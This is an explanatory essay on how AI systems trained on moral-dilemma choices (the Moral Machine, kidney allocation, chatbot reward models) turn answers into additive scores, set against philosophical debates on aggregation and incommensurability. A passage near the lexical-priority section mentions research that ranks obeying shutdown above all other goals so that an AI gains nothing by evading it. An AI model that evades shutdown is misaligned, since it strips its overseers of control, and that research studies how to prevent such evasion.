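# Do AI systems trained on moral dilemmas assume that values add up?

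## How answers to moral dilemmas become a score

Some AI systems take their moral judgements from people. Researchers show volunteers or paid workers a choice in which something bad happens either way, record what each person picks, and fit a statistical model that predicts the picks. The model can then rank options that nobody in the study saw. Researchers have tried this for self-driving cars that cannot avoid a collision and for programs that match kidney donors with patients. A similar method shapes the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

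The model usually gives each option a score, and the system that uses it ranks the option with the higher score first. The designers need one rule to turn the details of a dilemma, such as a child, an old man and a red light, into a single score, and another to combine a million people's opinions into one. The common rules use addition and averaging. People have long disagreed about whether moral values add up in this way, so it helps to know where the addition happens.

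### Cars, kidneys and chatbot replies

A *dilemma response* is a person's choice or rating when every available option has a moral cost, and a *respondent* is someone whose dilemma responses become training data. The best-known collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). The car's brakes fail, and it can stay on course or swerve. Each outcome kills a different group, and the visitor clicks on the more acceptable one. The software fills the groups from 20 characters, including a boy, a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat, with up to five on each side. It also varies who is in the car, who is on the crossing and whether the pedestrians have a green light. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies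 or territories. The visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any population.

The design limits what these data can show about whether values add up. In every dilemma, everyone in one group dies and nobody is injured, so visitors never weighed many broken legs against one death. The two groups are also the same size in ten of a session's 13 dilemmas. In two more, one group is identical to the other except for one to four extra characters. Only the remaining dilemma, which the software fills at random, can compare groups that differ in both size and kind of character, such as one child and four elderly men.

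The kidney data are much smaller and tidier. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 online workers which of two hypothetical patients should get a single available kidney. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). These differences make eight patient profiles, which can be paired in 28 ways. Every worker judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 choices.

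Chatbot developers collect comparisons between alternative replies to the same prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to rank such replies. Most of the prompts were everyday requests. Almost half asked the model to generate text, such as a short story, and others asked for facts or ideas, so few of the rankings are dilemma responses in the strict sense. Some chatbot data do set one value against another, however. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine a dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Raters favoured helpful and honest replies in one part of the dataset, and replies that did not go along with harmful requests in the other.

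The Moral Machine and the kidney survey both use a *forced choice*, in which the respondent must pick A or B. Respondents cannot answer "neither" or "I cannot compare them", so the data look as if every respondent could rank all the options.

### From choices to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a score, s, and takes the log-odds of choosing one option over another to equal the difference of their scores. As a probability:

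P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(s(A)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a simple model of how a person chooses. Each option has a fixed score, but the person perceives that score plus some random noise and picks the option with the higher total. If the noise is independent for each option and follows the Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The model assumes that the person can rank any two options (completeness) and that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity).

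The Thurstone model keeps this picture and changes the noise. Each option's value is now a bell curve around a typical value, m, and a choice amounts to drawing one value from each curve and taking the larger. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used this version for driving dilemmas. They gave every curve a variance of one half, so the difference between two draws has a variance of 1, and

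P(A over B) = Φ(m(A) − m(B))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A gap of 1 now gives 84%.

| Gap between scores | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 69% |
| 1 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

Much of the difference between the columns is a matter of units, since a Thurstone gap of about 0.62 also yields 73%.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Freedman and colleagues give a small example with three patients and 100 respondents per pair. In their example, 63 respondents choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. They write the Bradley–Terry model with p in place of exp(s), so that P(a over b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). With p(a) set at 1.00, the best fit is 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. These values predict counts of 64, 71 and 59, each off by one,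 because only two values can be adjusted to match three percentages.

Such scores measure how reliably people choose one option over another. Noothigattu and colleagues advise against reading them as amounts of moral value. They point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. Nearly everyone might choose the same option even if the difference in value were trivial. The scores also have no natural zero, since adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry score s would leave all the predictions unchanged.

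### Training a reward model, and training on it

A *reward model* learns from comparisons to give each option one number, and a second system then learns to produce options that score higher. For chatbots, the options are replies, and the reward model is a language model with a small addition. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, adds a linear layer to an existing model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to convert its internal state into a single score. In the standard method, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the model reads the whole prompt and reply, and only its output at the final word fragment is used as the score.

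The model trains on the comparisons in batches. It scores the preferred and rejected replies in each pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the rater would make the choice they did. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the preferred reply scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, and the second case affects the adjustment more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. This is a standard statistical method, applied here to rewards computed by a very large model.

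The second system was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that Ouyang and colleagues first trained to imitate answers their contractors had written. GPT-3 then wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the replies, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made GPT-3 more likely to produce the kinds of reply that scored highly.

Developers often limit this process with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Zeng and colleagues show that, under the best compromise, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(score / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a system is initially equally likely to give either of two replies whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1, training moves it to 73% and 27%, the same split as among the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives the favoured reply more than 99.99% of the time. A driving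 system that simply takes the highest-scoring option chooses the favoured one every time. A modest majority among respondents can therefore become a fixed policy.

This work is part of what researchers call *value learning*. They infer what a system should aim at from people's choices instead of writing it down, and they assume that some underlying measure of value explains those choices.

### Where things are combined

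Nothing so far involves adding up harms. The Bradley–Terry formula takes one score per option but doesn't specify how to compute it. Combining happens across the people an option affects, across kinds of consideration such as age or obedience to the law, and across respondents.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes a driving dilemma in which an empty car can either stay in its lane and kill a girl, an old woman and a dog, who are crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an infant, a woman and a dog, who are crossing legally. One of the paper's scoring rules is an *additive model*, which scores each option by summing separate contributions from each person or feature. The rule adds a weight for each character on the side that the car would save. It then subtracts a penalty if saving that side requires a swerve, and another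 if its pedestrians are crossing illegally.

This example applies the rule to two invented respondents. The first subtracts 0.4 for illegal crossing and 0.2 for swerving, and the second subtracts nothing for either.

| Side to save | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Girl, old woman, dog | 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.1 | 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.4 |
| Infant, woman, dog | 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.1 | 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 |
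| Gap in favour of the infant's side | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Adding the girl's 1.0 to the old woman's 0.6 is *aggregation across people*, which means combining the harms or benefits of different people so that many can outweigh one. By the same arithmetic, thirteen dogs at 0.1 each would outweigh the infant at 1.2, although the first respondent has never faced that choice and might find it absurd. Subtracting 0.4 for illegal crossing combines different kinds of consideration, because it puts breaking the law on the same scale as lives, where it counts as much as four dogs.

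The two respondents also disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first would save the infant's side 73% of the time and the second only 38%. Averaging their weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, puts the infant's side ahead by 0.25. A car that follows the higher score stays in its lane whenever this dilemma arises and kills the girl, the old woman and the dog.

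A system can combine things in one of these places and not in another. The kidney respondents always compared one patient with one other, so their answers involve no adding across people. Freedman and colleagues fitted two sets of scores to those answers. The first gives each of the eight patient profiles a separate parameter. The second instead adds up different kinds of considerations, building each profile's score from contributions for age, drinking and health. Since no respondent had compared two patients with three, they used the scores only to break ties between plans that treat the same number of patients. The program still adds across people when it breaks a tie, because it chooses the plan with the largest total score.

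The formula for a chatbot's reward model contains no explicit sum over people or considerations. The network reads the whole reply and produces a number, and whether it has learned something like a sum has to be tested. The model does merge different respondents' preferences, because the standard training data don't identify who made each comparison. An and Du (2026) therefore treat the loss function as an implicit voting rule in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify that rule as the Borda count, which ranks an option by how often it beats the others on average.

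### Why a chatbot's moral answers are harder to trace

When researchers fit an additive model directly to dilemma responses, its moral weights come only from those responses, and anyone with access to the model can read them. A general chatbot draws on many sources. It first learns to predict text; Zeng and colleagues cite Llama 3, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion word fragments from across the internet. It then learns to imitate example answers, and finally to produce answers that earn a higher reward score. That score is based on comparisons between answers, which may come from people, from another language model following written instructions, or from both. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the system to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

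A chatbot that always spares the larger group in a driving dilemma may have learned to do so from philosophy essays in its initial training text, from a contractor's sample answer, or from the reward model. A researcher can't tell which from the verdict alone. To attribute the behavior to the reward model, the researcher would have to check how the reward model scores answers to the same dilemma.

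## What it means for values to add up or share a scale

The rule that added up weights for a girl, an old woman and a dog rests on several assumptions that are easy to mistake for one. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), for example, uses the term "scalar fallacy" for collapsing several objectives into a weighted sum, which treats values as "linear and mutually compensatory". The term conflates three assumptions: that each option gets one number, that this number is a weighted sum, and that a gain in any value can make up for a loss in any other. A designer can give every option one number without accepting the other two assumptions.

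Six assumptions are worth keeping apart.

| Assumption | Example from a driving dilemma |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If sparing the boy beats sparing the man, and sparing the man beats sparing the dog, then sparing the boy beats sparing the dog |
| Single score | Every outcome has a number, and better outcomes have higher numbers |
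| Additivity | The number is a sum of separate contributions from people or features |
| Proportionality | Saving ten people contributes ten times as much as saving one |
| Compensation | Enough dogs outweigh a child, and enough of any good outweighs any other |

Small examples show that a person can hold the assumptions near the top of the table and reject those further down.

### Rankings that no score fits

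Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, treats this as a failure of completeness, meaning that neither option is better, yet they are not equal. A single score can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Engineers can avoid the single score by keeping the objectives separate and listing every option that no alternative beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang points out that this list doesn't identify hard choices either. It would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and it doesn't distinguish exactly equal options from the student's.

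Completeness does not guarantee transitivity. Suppose a respondent compares three kidney patients in pairs and always favours the one who does better on at least two of three considerations.

| Patient | Age | Drinking | General health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | youngest | middle | worst |
| Ben | oldest | least | middle |
| Cal | middle | most | best |

Ben beats Ann on drinking and health, Cal beats Ben on age and health, and Ann beats Cal on age and drinking. The respondent has a firm answer for every pair, but the answers form a cycle, so no three scores can reproduce them. If the respondent answers each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three patients the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer for every pair.

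### One number without a sum

Some people judge an outcome by how well off its worst-off person is. Suppose one policy leaves two people at welfare levels 3 and 9, and another leaves both at 4. By this rule the second policy is better, because its worst-off person is at 4 rather than 3. If we add up welfare instead, the first is better, with a total of 12 against 8. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, lists total welfare, average welfare and special concern for the worst off among the rival ways to evaluate an outcome.

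Relabelling cannot turn the worst-off rule into a sum. Suppose the first person's welfare rises from 3 to 5. If the second person is at 10, the outcome's score rises from 3 to 5. If the second person is at 2, the score stays at 2. In a sum, the first person's gain would add the same amount in both cases, so it couldn't matter in only one of them. The worst-off rule lacks what Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, calls separability, which roughly means that each part of a whole contributes independently of the other parts.

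The rule for combining values can change which option wins. Suppose three chatbot replies have marks for helpfulness and safety of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If the two weights sum to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so a weighted sum always gives one of the lopsided replies at least 0.5 and the balanced reply only 0.45. A rule that ranks replies by their lower mark picks the balanced one. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* makes the general point that weighted sums cannot reach some of the best available compromises. Adding is only part of the cause, because if the designer adds the square roots of the marks instead, the balanced reply gets 1.34 and the others get 1.

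Many learning systems also add up rewards over time. A reinforcement-learning agent usually collects a reward at each step and aims for the highest expected total. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that if an agent has several such totals and should make the lowest as high as possible, no single step-by-step reward can express this aim, unless one of the totals is the lowest whatever the agent does. Giving each outcome one number is therefore a weaker requirement than giving each step one reward and adding up the rewards.

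### Products, proportion and ceilings

Some rules that look like alternatives to addition are additive. Suppose a planner scores a treatment by multiplying its chance of success by the years of life it would add. A 50% chance of 20 years scores 10, and an 80% chance of 10 years scores 8. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and taking logarithms never changes the order of positive numbers. The planner could therefore add the natural logarithms of the chance and the years, get 2.30 and 2.08, and rank the treatments the same way.

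The two versions give the same ranking but different predictions of how often people will choose each treatment. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 88% will choose the first treatment if the gap is 2, and 56% if it is 0.22. Choice frequencies can therefore help to tell the two versions apart, but only if the formula correctly describes how inconsistently respondents choose.

Whether an additive model values lives in proportion to their number depends on what the designer adds up. If the model sums over individual people and gives similar people the same weight, ten people must count ten times as much as one. A model that sums over features can instead treat the number of people as one feature and apply any function the designer chooses to it. Suppose saving n lives contributes log₂(1 + n). One life then contributes 1, three contribute 2, seven contribute 3, and 1,023 contribute 10. Doubling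 the number of lives always less than doubles the contribution, but the contribution has no upper limit, so enough lives can still outweigh anything else on the scale.

A curve can also have a ceiling. Suppose a traffic planner scores a policy as the number of lives it saves plus m/(m + 1), where m is the minutes of travel time it saves. Each life adds 1, while the time term is 0.5 at m = 1, 0.99 at m = 99, and always below 1, so no amount of saved time outweighs a single life. The formula is additive and gives one number, but it doesn't allow compensation. With a similar ceiling on headaches, no number of them could outweigh a death. That verdict draws some people to *limited aggregation*, the view that lesser harms to many can outweigh a greater harm to one only if each lesser harm is serious enough in comparison.

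*Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two patterns of this kind that the philosopher James Griffin named. In "trumping", any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. The planner's formula has this pattern, since the smallest number of lives anyone can save is one. In "discontinuity", a large enough amount of the higher value outranks any amount of the lower one, but a smaller amount does not. If the planner counted years of life instead of lives, a full year would outrank any number of minutes, but a tenth of a year would not. Values can follow either pattern and still be measured exactly in numbers.

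### Lexical priority and its imitations

Under *lexical priority*, no amount of a lower value outweighs any loss of a higher one, just as in a dictionary the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The planner's formula gives lives this priority over minutes because lives come in whole numbers. Each additional life adds 1 on the scale, and any amount of saved time adds less than 1.

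If the higher value varies continuously, there are no such gaps. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives the standard proof. Let the higher value be years of life, any real number a, and the lower value be comfort, either 1 or 2. Suppose some score u represents the lexical ranking.

1. For every a, more comfort is better, so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1). Each a therefore has its own interval on the number line, from u(a, 1) to u(a, 2).
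2. If b is greater than a, then u(b, 1) is greater than u(a, 2), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. No two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, and since the intervals are separate, each contains a different one.
4. Mathematicians can put all the fractions in a list (first, second, third and so on), but no list contains all the real numbers. There are too few fractions to supply one for every a, so the score u cannot exist.

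The lexical ranking is complete and transitive but cannot be represented by a single score, so those two properties do not guarantee one. Varma (1989) complained in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* that the opposite claim appeared in finance textbooks.

The usual theory of choice under risk includes a continuity axiom, which rules out lexical priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on an earlier result that, without this axiom, each option gets a list of numbers rather than a single number. Options are compared by their first entries, and later entries only break ties. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose such a list for AI systems that people need to be able to switch off. Obeying a shutdown instruction would come first, and no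 amount of success at other tasks could make up for evading it. "Non-Archimedean" in their title means that some values are infinitely larger than others, so no number of copies of the smaller adds up to the larger.

Dean also shows that any finite set of consistently ranked options can be represented by a single score, so such a score can still fit real data. Suppose a dataset records years of life in steps of 0.1 and comfort on a scale from 0 to 10. The score 1,000 × years + comfort reproduces the lexical ranking exactly, because each step in years adds 100 and comfort adds at most 10. The score implies an *exchange rate*, which is the number of units of one good that a fitted model treats as equal in value to one unit of another. Here the rate is 1,000 units of comfort per year of life. If the system is later given an option with 200 units of comfort, it will give up a tenth of a year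 of life for it, but a person with lexical priorities would not. The dataset could not have revealed this difference, because its comfort scale stops at 10.

### Comparable options and common scales

Two values are *commensurable* if a common scale measures both, so that enough of one makes up for a loss of the other. Two options are *comparable* if one is better or they are equal, whether or not a common scale exists. A person with lexical priorities can compare every pair of options and still deny that the values are commensurable.

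Philosophers do not use these words consistently. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that "incommensurable" covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Wang, for instance, uses the word for options like the student's, which are incomparable in the sense just given.

People can compare options that contain different kinds of value if they have a ranking of those options. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a reward signal allows only one respect in which an action is good. Smoking a cigarette is good for immediate pleasure and bad for health, and they expect reasons this different in kind to be more than numbers that can always be added up. But in an example of Wang's, a shopper prefers three apples with four oranges to five apples with two oranges, although apples and oranges differ in kind.

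The best-known argument that people sometimes lack one is the small-improvement argument. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly better-paid legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the original careers were not equal, and since neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them.

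Critics generally grant that the pay rise leaves people undecided, but dispute why. Some think one career is better, or the two are equal, and we don't know which. Others blame the vagueness of "better". Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we count their hairs, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the careers example cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness about "better" rules out incomparability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle he relies on.

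Chang instead adds a fourth relation, being "on a par". She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so Mozart and the last sculptor are comparable. Chang holds that one small step in the series cannot make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

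Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that Chang's argument works like the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop the sand being a heap, but removing enough grains does. In his view, Chang's small steps seem harmless only because "is comparable with" is vague.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and each answer has a different consequence for scoring. If people simply don't know which option is better, a correct set of scores may exist and respondents are guessing at it. If "better" is vague, several sets of scores may fit its meaning equally well. If some options are on a par or incomparable, giving each a single score misdescribes them, because equal scores imply that the tiniest improvement to one would make it better than the other.

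Forced choices hide the difference between options that are incomparable and options that are nearly equal in value. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who has to pick between incomparable options may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices would give the two options nearly equal scores and treat the reversals as noise.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

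Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels imagined two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One drowns the boy, while the other finds him already drowning and lets him die. Rachels judged the two equally bad and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in itself, in euthanasia or anywhere else. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this style of argument. As Brown explains the objection, the argument covertly assumes that value is additive. The difference may have no effect in the drowning cases, but a factor's effect can vary from case to case.

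Brown illustrates this with a view inspired by Immanuel Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. No fixed weight for happiness fits both cases, because it would have to be positive for the virtuous person and negative for the vicious one. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar reversal in AI systems. Whether a user wants a system to stay on depends on what she has just told it to do, so any fixed value for staying on will be wrong after some instructions.

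The same thing can happen in a driving model. Suppose respondents subtract 0.6 when an adult crosses illegally and nothing when a toddler does, since toddlers don't know the law. A model with one weight for illegal crossing will learn a penalty between 0 and 0.6, so it will subtract too little for adults and too much for toddlers.

A modeller can make the model additive again by adding a feature. In the Kantian case, happiness could contribute +1 and "happy and vicious" a further −2, so a vicious person's happiness counts as −1 overall. Brown argues that, for almost any way of valuing whole situations, someone can divide the situations into parts whose values add up correctly. He concludes that additivity is a significant claim only when the parts could exist on their own, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. The philosopher Schwarz defends the view that something's overall value is the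 sum of the values of its features. For a fitted model, the claim that respondents' judgements are additive is strong and testable if the researcher lists only age, sex, species and legality, but it is close to empty if the researcher can keep adding features until every case fits.

### What a fitted score measures

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) stresses that a person's ranking of options contains no information about how strongly she feels. The gaps between Bradley–Terry scores reflect only how reliably people choose, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows that this can differ greatly from how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice, so the model assigns both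 improvements the same large gap. When respondents split evenly over which of two people should die, the gap is zero, although both people's lives are at stake.

Such errors can make a developer choose the wrong system. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one chatbot corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a rival makes small improvements to two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no method that learns only from which reply people prefer can always identify the best available system.

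They also asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test favours the first model, which had trained on the kind of answer it was predicting, and the labelers didn't actually pay anything. Even so, the result suggests that choices alone are a poor guide to what people say an improvement is worth. They also argue, less convincingly, that the Bradley–Terry model requires the stated amounts to follow a logistic curve, which the amounts did not. The formula describes inconsistency in repeated choices between the same two replies, and it doesn't restrict how the size of an improvement varies from one pair to another.

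Adding fitted scores raises another problem, because the choice of scale can change which total is higher. In the three-patient example from Freedman and colleagues, the fitted values were 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls such values strengths and also uses their logarithms, which here are 0, −0.56 and −0.92. Both sets predict the same choices between any two patients, but they can rank groups differently. A plan that treats one patient like a and two like c has a total strength of 1.80, while a plan that treats three like b has 1.71. With logarithms, the totals are −1.84 and −1.68, so the second plan ranks higher.

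| Plan | Sum of strengths | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One like a, two like c | 1.80 | −1.83 |
| Three like b | 1.71 | −1.69 |

The first plan scores higher if the program adds strengths, and the second scores higher if it adds logarithms. We cannot tell from the respondents' answers which method is right, because nobody compared groups of patients. Brown notes that addition makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero, such as length or weight. The logarithmic scores have no such zero. The strengths have a fixed zero, but it comes from the formula for choice probabilities and does not mean that treating a patient has no value.

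The comparisons must also connect the options. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which raters compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. Adding 5 to every poem's score would not change any prediction about the data. A reward model trained on that dataset will still give both a poem and a program a score, and one score will usually be higher, but no rater's answer supports that ranking.

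## Whether harms to different people add up

Anyone who adds up scores for different people needs a reason to think that the harms those scores represent add up too. Philosophers usually study this question with rescue cases, in which a rescuer can help only one of two groups. They disagree about whether enough small harms can outweigh a death, and some deny that the number of people in each group matters at all.

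In a hypothetical case that makes the disagreement precise, a rescuer can take only one of three options, and each harm has a severity score, with death at 100.

| Option | Harm the rescuer prevents | Severity for each person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One person dies | 100 | 100 |
| B | Ten people each lose an arm | 60 | 600 |
| C | Ten thousand people each lose a finger | 35 | 350,000 |

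### Adding every harm

*Full aggregation* implies that the rescuer should choose C. It requires two premises: each person's harm has a finite weight that stays the same however many others suffer the same harm, and the rescuer should prevent the greatest total weight. If both are true, enough cases of any harm, even a mild headache, outweigh a death.

The usual defence of the first premise is that if every life matters equally, saving the 101st person matters as much as saving the third. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, who defends full aggregation, also argues by small steps. Some number of lost arms seems worse than one death, some larger number of lost hands seems worse than those lost arms, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than the death. Anyone who disagrees must either reject transitivity or find a step at which no number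 of the slightly milder harms is worse than the more severe ones.

Health economists measure harms in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is as valuable to a person as one year in full health. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, imagine an ailment that takes away 0.001 QALY a year from age 20 to age 80, or 0.06 QALY in all. Someone who dies at 20 instead of 80 loses 60 QALYs, so a thousand cases of the ailment count as much as the death. A Norwegian committee proposed counting each QALY three times for people who face large health burdens. It would then take three thousand cases to equal the death, but the harms would still add up.

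Many people object that no number of trivial ailments should outweigh a life. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, by their cost per QALY. Capping teeth ranked above treating fatal appendicitis, and the state dropped the ranking after a public outcry. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, gives two possible explanations for the outcry. People may have wanted deaths to count for more, which full aggregation allows, or they may have rejected the idea that any number of capped teeth could outweigh a life.

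### Refusing to add

John Taurek's 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?* argues that a harm is bad for the person who suffers it, and that nobody suffers the combined harm of a group. Taurek concludes that five deaths are not a greater overall harm than one. A surgeon who has time for either one long life-saving operation or five short ones may therefore save the one patient. Henning's *Numbers without aggregation* (2023) notes that readers often take Taurek to require a lottery, but he allows the surgeon to choose either the one or the five.

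Thomas Nagel described another method that avoids adding. The rescuer compares people's claims to be helped, two at a time, and favors the stronger claim in each pair. This reflects the fact that each person has a separate life to lose, and it ranks A above B and B above C. Nagel thought a full theory of justice should combine this method with adding.

Both approaches have consequences that most people find hard to accept. Taurek's view allows the surgeon to let five patients die because of a mere preference for the sixth. Pairwise comparison requires the rescuer to save one person from death even if the alternative is to save any number of people from paralysis.

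Frances Kamm tried to show that numbers matter without adding anything up. Suppose one castaway is on the first island and two are on the second. The lone castaway's claim balances the claim of one of the two, and the remaining person's claim breaks the tie. Michael Otsuka replied that if we compare claims one at a time, the lone castaway's claim ties separately with each of the other two. The remaining person's claim can break the first tie only if we keep counting their companion's claim and combine the two, which is adding them up.

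Henning argues from voting instead. People with a lot at stake have a claim to a say in the decision, and a rescuer can respect these claims equally by giving each person one vote. If all the castaways vote for their own rescue, the larger group wins. If they had agreed on a different rule, the rescuer should follow it. In many countries, for example, patients who need several organs can join the waiting list, although the same organs could usually save several other people. Henning sees nothing wrong with this if the affected people helped make the rule democratically.

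Adding up harms and taking a vote lead to the same choice when everyone faces the same harm and votes for their own rescue. So visitors to the Moral Machine who always spared the larger group did not necessarily believe that deaths add up.

### Adding only harms that are close enough

Many people think we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. Many also think we should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a principle that fits both judgements, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It develops the idea of limited aggregation found in earlier work by Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, and has five parts:

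1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the rescuer cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total strength of relevant claims.

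The fourth part limits which claims are added up. A weak claim that fails this test is not counted at all, so no number of such claims can change the result.

Voorhoeve explains the cut-off by imagining each person's point of view in turn. People may care more about themselves than about strangers, within limits. Someone with a brain growth that causes constant, severe headaches could reasonably spend their money on a cure rather than on saving a stranger's life, but someone with a small, nearly painless cyst on one hand could not. So only the headaches are relevant when the alternative is a death. If even the people with cysts ought to put the stranger first, they and the stranger should agree on whom to save, and a rescuer has no need to count the people on each side.

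Critics doubt that this view can be turned into policy. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, report the complaint that it does not specify which harms are relevant to which, or how many cases of paralysis outweigh one death. Full aggregation counts every harm, so only the second question arises, and there are established methods for answering it. A more serious difficulty arises when there are three groups.

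### A cycle that no score can fit

We can apply the principle to A, B and C if we measure a claim's strength by severity and treat the claim as relevant when it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim. The fraction is arbitrary, but other cut-offs produce similar examples.

- **A or B:** An arm, at 60, is more than half as severe as a death, so the arms count. Their total of 600 beats 100, and the rescuer chooses B.
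- **B or C:** A finger, at 35, is more than half as severe as an arm, so the fingers count. Their total of 350,000 beats 600, and the rescuer chooses C.
- **A or C:** A finger is less than half as severe as a death, so the fingers do not count. The rescuer chooses A.

| Rule | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | B | C | C |
| Pairwise comparison | A | B | A |
| Limited aggregation, with the half rule | B | C | A |

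No set of scores reproduces the last row, because its choices form a cycle like the one among the kidney patients Ann, Ben and Cal. But this cycle comes from a principle that many philosophers take seriously.

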